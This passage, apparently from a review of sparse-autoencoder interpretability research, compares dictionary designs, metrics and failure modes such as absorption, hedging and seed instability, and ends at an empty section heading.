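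One drawback of TopK SAEs is that they use exactly k latents for every token, however much or little there is to represent. They also overfit to the k used in training. Keeping more than k latents after training improves reconstruction slightly at first, then makes it much worse as more are added. Adding the loss for 4k latents to the training objective, with a weight of one eighth, fixes this but makes reconstruction at k slightly worse.

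BatchTopK, proposed by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxes TopK's fixed number of active latents per token. It keeps the Bk largest readings in a batch of B tokens, so k becomes an average. Suppose k = 2, and one token has readings of 9, 8 and 7 while another has 3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 0.2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 3. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that TopK acts like a penalty per active latent that varies from token to token, while BatchTopK applies the same penalty per active latent across the batch.

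BatchTopK SAEs used anywhere from one to more than 80 latents on a token. They reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs at the same average L0. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k tested, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less except at the sparsest setting.

BatchTopK's drawback is that whether a latent fires depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, researchers switch to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in several batches, so the SAE they use differs slightly from the one they trained. Researchers have still adopted the method, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it with the fixed threshold for all its SAEs.

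All these rules improve reconstruction for a given number of active latents, but they don't seem to make the latents much easier to understand. In the JumpReLU study, five people gave 405 ratings to latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs without knowing which type each latent came from, and found the three types about equally interpretable.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Every rule so far treats the dictionary as a flat list, which causes trouble when one feature implies another. Suppose a model represents the name "Lily" as g + s, where g is a direction for female words, s is a direction specific to Lily, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE could activate one latent for g and another for s. But a single latent pointing along g + s reconstructs the vector equally well with one active latent instead of two, so training for sparsity favors turning the "female" latent off whenever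 the name is Lily. Researchers call this problem "absorption".

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage it. They put the latents in a fixed order, choose several cut-off points m, and require the first m latents to rebuild the input by themselves at each one:

L = Σ_m |x − b_d − Σ_{i≤m} f_i d_i|²

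where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, since each smaller dictionary sits inside the next.

In the example, suppose the "female" latent comes before a cut-off and the "Lily" latent after it. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 1 with the "female" latent on and 2 with it off. It is now better to keep that latent on, so the "Lily" latent only has to add s. Early latents therefore tend to be general and later ones specific.

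On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary ones but were better at isolating known concepts. Their results on such tasks held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse, which matters for anyone who wants a very large dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, even with the latents ordered, two training runs may still produce different sets of useful ones.

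### Dictionaries with millions of latents

Before May 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They still used an L1 penalty, but multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder column, so that shrinking the value and lengthening the column to match would not reduce the penalty.

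They chose the training settings using scaling laws, which predict a larger run's results from those of small runs. When compute was divided optimally between latents and training steps, the SAE's loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of steps.

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents, meaning those that didn't fire in 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

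The best-known latent fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and nearby attractions. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. To check that the latent represented the bridge, the team had another Claude model score about 1,000 examples, and it rated those with strong activations as highly consistent with that interpretation.

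Templeton and colleagues then steered the model with such latents. If a latent has value f_i, holding it at a chosen value c adds (c − f_i)d_i to the residual stream, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. With the bridge latent held at a very high value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the altered model to the public as "Golden Gate Claude". This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes about, but weaker evidence that the latent is a unit of the model's own computation, because many directions will change the output if the push is strong. Later benchmarks compared this kind of steering with simpler methods.

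A dictionary of 34 million latents was too small to cover what the model knew. Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners. Assuming a hundred or more such places per neighbourhood, he estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained, most of them very rare. He called these features dark matter and thought it might be impossible to find features below some frequency without a much more efficient method. His estimate also assumes that each place has its own feature, but a model could represent many places as combinations of more common features.

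Two weeks after the Claude results, Gao and colleagues reported a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without countermeasures. To keep latents alive, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detected its own direction. They also added a small loss that trains the dead latents with the highest readings to predict the error left by the live ones, which gives those dead latents a gradient they would otherwise lack.

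Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error in terms of the number of latents and k, the number active per token. According to the formula, when k is 32, increasing the number of latents from 1 million to 16 million lowers the unexplained variance from about 36% to 30%, and no number of latents would bring it below 20%. They suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

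Training data also limits dictionary size. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, ten times as many latents would need about 4.5 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per latent would fall by more than half. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue indefinitely.

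### Open suites and later work

Few outsiders can study GPT-4's or Claude's activations, so much later work uses dictionaries for open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The suite covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents per dictionary. It also includes residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents at four depths in each model.

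The suite combines JumpReLU thresholds with Matryoshka training. It replaces the plain L0 penalty with one proportional to (L0 − L*)², where L* is the target number of active latents, so the team can aim for 10 or 100 directly. It also penalizes latents that fire too often. These changes address two of the main drawbacks of the original JumpReLU method. The team also adapted the dictionaries to the chat versions of the models by continuing to train them on the models' own answers to users' prompts.

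Gemma Scope 2's largest dictionaries are much smaller than the largest of 2024. Google DeepMind focused instead on covering every layer, which is more useful for tracing a computation through a model. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged that it had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority. From late 2024, Anthropic likewise published less about larger SAEs and more about crosscoders, whose latents span several layers, and transcoders, which approximate MLP layers.

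### Measuring what a dictionary loses

Researchers usually report L0 together with a measure of accuracy, since it is easy to improve either at the expense of the other. The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained:

1 − Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|²

where x̄ is the average activation vector. This measure counts an error by its size, regardless of whether the model uses the part of the vector that is wrong.

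Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's predictions instead. It is the percentage that Bricken and colleagues reported for their one-layer transformer:

1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss when the activations are set to zero. The zero baseline makes reconstructions look especially good in the residual stream, where it removes everything earlier layers computed and leaves the model doing little better than guessing.

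For example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and setting the stream to zero raises it to 12.0. Suppose also that training with compute C gives a loss of 1.7 plus a term proportional to C^(−0.15). We can then calculate the compute needed to train a model whose loss matches that of the original with the dictionary inserted.

| Loss with the dictionary inserted | Loss recovered | Training compute for the same loss, relative to the original |
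|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 99% | 15% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.006% |

In this example, a score of 98% means that the reconstruction makes the model as bad as one trained with a thirtieth of the compute, even though 98% sounds like a nearly complete description of the activations. The last improvements in a language model's loss are small and take a lot of compute, and an imperfect reconstruction removes them first.

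GPT-4 shows the same contrast. Inserting the 16-million-latent dictionary gave a loss recovered of 98.2%, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the compute figure. Lucius Bushnaq has also argued for it, and guessed that most SAEs would score only 1 to 10%. He added that a circuit usually runs through several layers, so studying one means inserting several dictionaries, which may increase the loss further.

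The compute measure requires a precise scaling curve, which usually means training a series of smaller models in the same way. OpenAI had such models, but most researchers don't. A plain increase in loss is easier to report and obscures less than loss recovered, although the same increase matters more in a strong model than in a weak one. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses another percentage, 2 − L_SAE/L_model, which would give 90% for the second row of the table. It warns readers not to compare this percentage with the score in SAE Lens, a software library that still uses the zero baseline.

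One response is to train the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions as well as reconstruct its activations. McDougall and colleagues did this at the end of training for some of their dictionaries, adding a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Another method, described by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics research, fine-tunes the language model to work with a fixed dictionary, using small corrections that affect at most 3% of the parameters. This improves the loss, but because the dictionary doesn't change, the improvement doesn't mean that its latents capture more.

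A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own latent, with no error and an L0 of 1. They therefore ran other tests, including whether single latents matched known concepts in 61 classification tasks and whether removing a latent changed the scores of only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests too. But when the team looked at randomly chosen activations instead of the strongest ones, a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, were still not adequately monosemantic.

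## Ways a dictionary can get features wrong

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with few active latents and still misrepresent the model's features. Some mistakes come from the training objective, so they appear even in artificial data where every feature is a single sparse direction, the case SAEs are designed for. Others arise because a language model's features may not all be single directions.

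### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a latent for mathematics may become one for algebra and one for geometry. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting in 2023. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it through spelling, because the correct first letter of a token is always known. They used Google's first Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover the model Gemma 2 2B.

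One dictionary with 16,000 latents splits the feature "starts with L" into two latents, one for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital "L". To find such splits, the team trained a classifier for each letter on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). If adding one latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the feature as split. Sparser dictionaries had more splits.

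This kind of splitting does little harm, since the two latents together still cover the words that start with L. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in what a latent detects. In a dictionary for layer 3, one latent seems to detect tokens that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe can read the first letter from the same activations. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

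The team checked this by setting latents to zero while the model named the first letter of "short". Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer made a significant difference.

The reason is the same as in the "Lily" example, and counting active latents shows why. Let s and t be orthogonal unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for whatever else is particular to "short". Other S-words then have the activation vector s, and "short" has s + t. Both dictionaries below reconstruct every word exactly.

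| Decoder directions | Active latents on other S-words | Active latents on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 | 2 |
| s and s + t | 1 | 1 |

If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other words starting with S, the first dictionary uses an average of 0.30 latents per input and the second uses 0.25. Any penalty on active latents therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short".

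Gradient descent can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues let a number δ between 0 and 1 measure the degree of absorption. The encoder direction of the "starts with S" latent is s − δt, and the decoder direction of the "short" latent is t + δs. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average L1 penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

p_both (2 − δ) + p_parent

where p_both is the share of inputs with both features and p_parent the share with only the general one. Every small increase in δ lowers the loss. If the strength of the general feature varies from input to input, absorption may be partial. In one simulation, the general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

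To measure absorption in real dictionaries, the team counted tokens on which the probe was right, none of the letter's own latents activated, and one other latent that partly shared the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found such tokens in every dictionary they tested, and more of them in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. Absorption is a problem for monitoring a model with, say, a latent for deception, because the latent's strongest examples look right and don't show where it fails to activate.

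### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

Suppose a dictionary has a single latent and there are two features, u and v, again of length one and at right angles. Feature v occurs only together with u: 30% of inputs are u alone and 10% are u + v. If the latent points exactly along u, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses v in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent towards v makes it slightly wrong on the first group but recovers part of v in the second. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the latent points along about 0.96u + 0.29v. Minimising the reconstruction error therefore produces a blend, even though u alone would be the right answer. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't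 help, because the blended latent fires on the same inputs as one along u.

A latent can mix features even when they don't form a strict hierarchy. If two features occur together less often than chance would predict and the dictionary is missing one of them, the latent for the other picks up a negative amount of the missing feature. If the features are positively correlated but not hierarchical, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent the mixing, because a mixed latent fires on some extra inputs and the penalty discourages this.

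Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training, alongside copies without the additions. If an old latent had contained some of a feature that a new latent now represents, its decoder direction should shift along the new latents' directions more than along random ones. This happened at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, most strongly at 4,096 and below. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking such files.

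Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption, at least at these sizes. Matryoshka SAEs have the same tradeoff, because their small inner dictionaries prevent absorption but are narrow enough to cause hedging.

### Different seeds, different latents

If a dictionary listed the features a model has, two training runs should produce the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that saw identical data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

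Two training runs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of their latents, and two on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. The overlap fell when dictionaries had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run evidently misses interpretable latents that another would find.

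Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents vary between training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each latent's nearest match in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These percentages are not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model is small and the test compares only decoder directions.

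The unstable latents matter less. On average, they fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents aren't random, though, because together they occupy much the same part of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions change.

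A simulation suggests why. The team created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Separate runs almost always found the other 80, but a latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and each run learns one of them. Shared subspaces can therefore produce unstable latents, but the simulation doesn't show that they are the only cause in GPT-2.

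Some designs make latents more stable but reconstruct activations less accurately. SAEs with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64. The team also pooled latents from several runs, started new SAEs from the most reproducible ones and trained them briefly, which made the SAEs more stable than ordinary ones while explaining nearly as much variance. But reproducibility doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so many runs may produce the same "starts with S" latent with the same gap at "short". The measure is more useful as a negative test, because few latents were stable when the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

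### The structure of the remaining error

Olah used "dark matter" to mean features too rare for any dictionary to find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the term for everything an SAE leaves unexplained, and finds that much of it is predictable.

They fitted a matrix that predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation vector x. It explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. Missing features would produce this pattern, because if the model stores a feature along some direction and the dictionary has no latent for it, a linear map can still read the feature from x and predict part of the error. The error's squared length was even easier to predict. In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they studied, a linear probe explained about 80 to 95% of its variance. Larger and smaller dictionaries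 mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

The part of the error that the matrix can't predict is more worrying because, in the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Wider dictionaries reduced only the linear part. If that trend continues, some error will remain at any width, which fits the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the latents harder to interpret than for the linear part. Yet the nonlinear error still harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Replacing the encoder with a search reduced this error only slightly, so the amortisation gap explains little of it.

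Standard measures can also understate the error. In some models, a single direction carries nearly all the variance of the activations, and an SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the error with this direction left out. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Together, these figures imply that the dominant direction holds about 99.9% of the total variance. With 64 latents active per token, the unexplained share in the other directions ranged from 12% to 33% across the tested models.

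### A theory in which larger dictionaries recover

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of this evidence, which all seems to count against models having a definite set of features, is what we would expect if such features exist and dictionaries are too small or too sparse to capture them all.

Peng and colleagues' theory, published in October 2026, assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this assumption, every vector the model produces is an exact sum of at most K directions, with positive strengths, from a fixed list of M, and the directions are spread out enough that no two sparse combinations give the same vector. If the inputs also cover every combination of K features widely enough, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors with fewer active entries, and any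 smaller dictionary must use at least 2K entries for some input. They call the features on the list atomic.

A real dictionary has fewer latents than there are atoms and fits the data only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents with a nearly optimal reconstruction error recovers every atom for which

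p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more and more of the list, from the most common atoms downwards. The proof requires that no atom always accompanies another, and that the dictionary may use exactly as many active latents as there are active atoms.

If the i-th most common atom occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only on the order of √m of a dictionary's m atoms, or about 360 of 131,072, ignoring constants. Dictionaries in simulations recovered a much larger share.

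Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of 90 million texts.

First, the theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should survive in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes. Common features were more likely to survive than rare ones.

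Dictionaries trained on different datasets should also share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched, depending on the pair of datasets. Principal component analysis finds directions that depend much more on the data. For most pairs, almost none of its directions matched, and the match never exceeded 15%.

The third prediction is that large enough dictionaries should have latents for both the general and specific features in a hierarchy, even if medium-sized dictionaries lose the general one. The principle needs a separate proof here because the general feature is active whenever a specific one is. For example, if the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat" and the dictionary has one latent for all three, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of the others mixed in, as in hedging. With two latents, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet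 and cat", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, one can again fire for all pets.

The team tested this on letter prefixes, places and species, and the two largest dictionaries had the best recovery at every level of each hierarchy. For the prefix "a", recovery fell and then rose again as the dictionaries grew. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent that catches at least 87% of the cases in each of four groups, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". The closest equivalent in the 2,048-latent dictionary catches only 24% of "ab" and 34% of "ap", while the closest equivalent in the largest dictionary catches at least 93% of every group.

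However, the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that the main cause of splitting here was too tight a limit on active latents, and it helps to explain why absorption grew with width in the Gemma dictionaries. Merging "starts with S" into "short" frees a latent, which is useful if every active latent is penalized or the limit is too low for the features present, but not if the limit allows a latent for each feature.

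The hierarchy theorem also depends on an assumption about the features' strengths. Absorption subtracts the specific feature's strength from the general feature's, and a latent can't be negative. Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger, which would make the difference negative, so full absorption is ruled out. In the simulations that produced absorption, the two features were equally strong or nearly so. Nobody knows which assumption better fits language models.

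The disagreement between seeds may not contradict the first two results. A larger dictionary adds mostly rare features, whose recovery the principle doesn't guarantee, so the share of latents on which two runs agree can fall while the number of common features they agree on rises. But about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had no match. The theory can attribute these to mixtures of atoms, but that explanation would fit almost any failure to match unless someone can identify the mixtures in advance.

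Embedding models are closely related to language models, but evidence from them carries over only in part. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and training places texts with similar meanings near each other. This vector is the model's final output, and it mainly has to represent the text's content. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token at every layer, and these vectors also hold intermediate results that later layers need and instructions for predicting the next token. No later part of an embedding model uses its final vector, so experiments on that vector can't show that a recovered feature is a unit of further computation. The results still make it more plausible that the meaning of text breaks down into stable, sparse parts. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

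### Features with more than one dimension

Even a perfect dictionary of single directions would be unsuited to features that need several directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found such features in the language models Mistral and Llama, which arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. A circle keeps every pair of consecutive days adjacent, which a line cannot do because the week repeats, and moving forward a day is a rotation through a seventh of a turn. An SAE can give each day its own latent, but a list of seven latents doesn't show that the days form a circle or what order they come in.

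Whether such circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Chris Olah admitted that his team's earlier definition had combined the claim that every feature has a single dimension with the claim that features behave linearly, adding together and scaling with their strength. He thought the second claim was much more important. A circle can satisfy it if each point marks a direction from the origin, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the origin giving how strongly the day is present.

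By the same reasoning, one can describe the circle as a continuous family of one-dimensional features. Olah suggested a way to test whether this description is natural. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between the days have meaning that a list of seven separate features leaves out.

A circle is a simple manifold, a curve or surface on which nearby points represent similar things. Other features, such as colours and dates, may also lie on curved manifolds. An SAE needs many latents to cover a manifold, one for each stretch, and it can divide the manifold into stretches in many ways. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, Bhalla and others argued in 2026 that this is a reason to expect different random seeds to give different latents.

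One remedy is to group the dictionary's directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of active latents. If D_b contains the directions in block b and α_b contains their coefficients, the reconstruction is the sum of D_b α_b over all blocks, and a suitable penalty is the sum of the lengths |α_b|. If a block's directions are at right angles, rotating them within their subspace and adjusting the coefficients changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The method therefore only has to find the plane that contains the days, and a researcher can examine the shape inside it afterwards. Fel and colleagues applied block-sparse dictionaries to vision models in 2026 to capture manifolds of visual concepts.

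Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with atomic features. Correlations between one-dimensional features are enough to produce curved shapes, even if the directions are unrelated, and small sets of latents in their embedding dictionaries reproduced manifolds for dates and colours. The choice between the two descriptions is therefore partly a matter of convenience. A researcher who wants to know how a model computes "three days after Saturday" will probably find it more useful to treat the days of the week as a circle, because the computation is a rotation.

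### One direction, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) challenges the claim that Olah considered essential. He used gradient descent to find a vector v and four numbers to multiply it by. Adding each of the four products to a model's activations steered the model towards a different task, such as writing responses with a negative tone, and not towards the other three. The same direction thus had a different meaning at each strength, although on the linear view a change of strength should only make one meaning weaker or stronger.

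In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that steered a model towards different tasks, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. On the linear view, the sum should have combined the first two. He published the results in November 2026 and advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations rather than linearity when they design interventions.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that these vectors are not natural. He trained them to have strange effects, and the model may never produce anything like them when it reads ordinary text, so features found by an SAE, or by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another, might behave better. But Hewitt sees no reason to call those features more natural, since averages in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the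 quality of the text. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may be truly linear.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives Hewitt some support. He took steering vectors for 950 concepts in a version of Gemma 2 2B, made by four methods at five layers, and broke each one down into SAE latents. The latents for the intended concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Vectors that steer towards a concept evidently differ from latents that seem to detect it. The mismatch could come from either the vectors or the latents, since absorption and hedging would also distort the latents.

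Hewitt's answer is fair about steering, but his results don't settle how a model represents features on ordinary text. An MLP layer can produce effects like his even if its normal inputs are all sums of feature directions. Suppose adding a vector at strength s makes one neuron output ReLU(s − 1), which promotes task A. A second neuron outputs ReLU(s − 3), which promotes task B and suppresses task A twice as strongly as the first neuron promotes it. At strength 2, the neurons output 1 and 0, so only task A is promoted. At strength 5, they output 4 and 2, so the effects on task A cancel and only task B is promoted. With thousands of neurons and a free choice of direction, an optimiser has many such combinations to exploit.

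A direct test would check whether ordinary text ever moves the model's activations along Hewitt's vectors to the strengths he used, and what that text is about. Until someone does this, the experiments are mainly evidence against the common inference that a direction that steers a model is one of its features. The Golden Gate Bridge latent has other evidence, since it also fires on text and pictures of the bridge, but for many steering vectors the only evidence is their effect on the output.

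## Tests of causal effect and practical use

A latent can have a clear label and still have little or no effect on the model's output. For example, a latent with direction d might fire on the word "file". If the weights of every later layer map d to nearly zero, the label is correct, but removing the latent would leave the output almost unchanged. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) therefore treats describing a component and validating the description as separate steps.

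Researchers usually validate a label by removing the latent or forcing it on and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. Pushing activations strongly in almost any direction changes the output somehow, so a good test compares the effect on the predicted output with the effect on everything else. It also needs a control that shows the score a dictionary would get if there were nothing to find.

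### Dictionaries for random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it can't contain learned features. Yet many latents from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled one-layer transformer were easy to describe because they fired on a single token. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For some networks, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. The other networks were the original models before their first training step.

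Researchers fitted TopK SAEs to trained and random networks and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each SAE. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent. In small models, latents from the trained network scored higher than those from the random one. In the largest model, the two sets of scores overlapped.

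In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. Without this noise, a random network gives each token a consistent vector, which seems to be enough for a dictionary to find latents that someone can describe.

The latents from random models are simpler than those from trained models, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, and latents tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. A "file" latent can get as high a score on the usual measure as an abstract one, so the result is stronger evidence against the measure than against dictionaries. Heap and colleagues also cite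 a study of chess by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder directions in another. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

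The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on every test. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones, and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. A causal test measured whether changing some latents could make the model say that Paris is in Japan without affecting its answers about other facts about Paris. The soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.73 on this test, and the trained ones scored 0.72.

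This is less damaging than it sounds, because a soft-frozen direction is far from random. The activation space has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction allowed to turn up to 37° can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Training can therefore add considerable structure to these dictionaries.

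The fully frozen versions are a fairer control, and they did worse on most tests. They explained only about 60% of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on the causal test. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the average for a trained dictionary was 0.90.

The exception is probing, in which researchers pick the one latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment or a profession, and use it to classify new texts. A trained dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70, and so did one with a frozen decoder, but its encoder, which decides when a latent fires, was still free to learn. With a frozen encoder the accuracy was 0.65, still well above the 0.50 of guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

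They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When features varied realistically in frequency, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. The task is hard because the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) gives a requirement of about 100 dimensions, which is all the data has. But when all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so training can find the feature directions in at least some data with this many features in 100 dimensions.

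Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. They suggest that new designs should have to clearly beat the frozen versions.

### From a geometric match to a causal test

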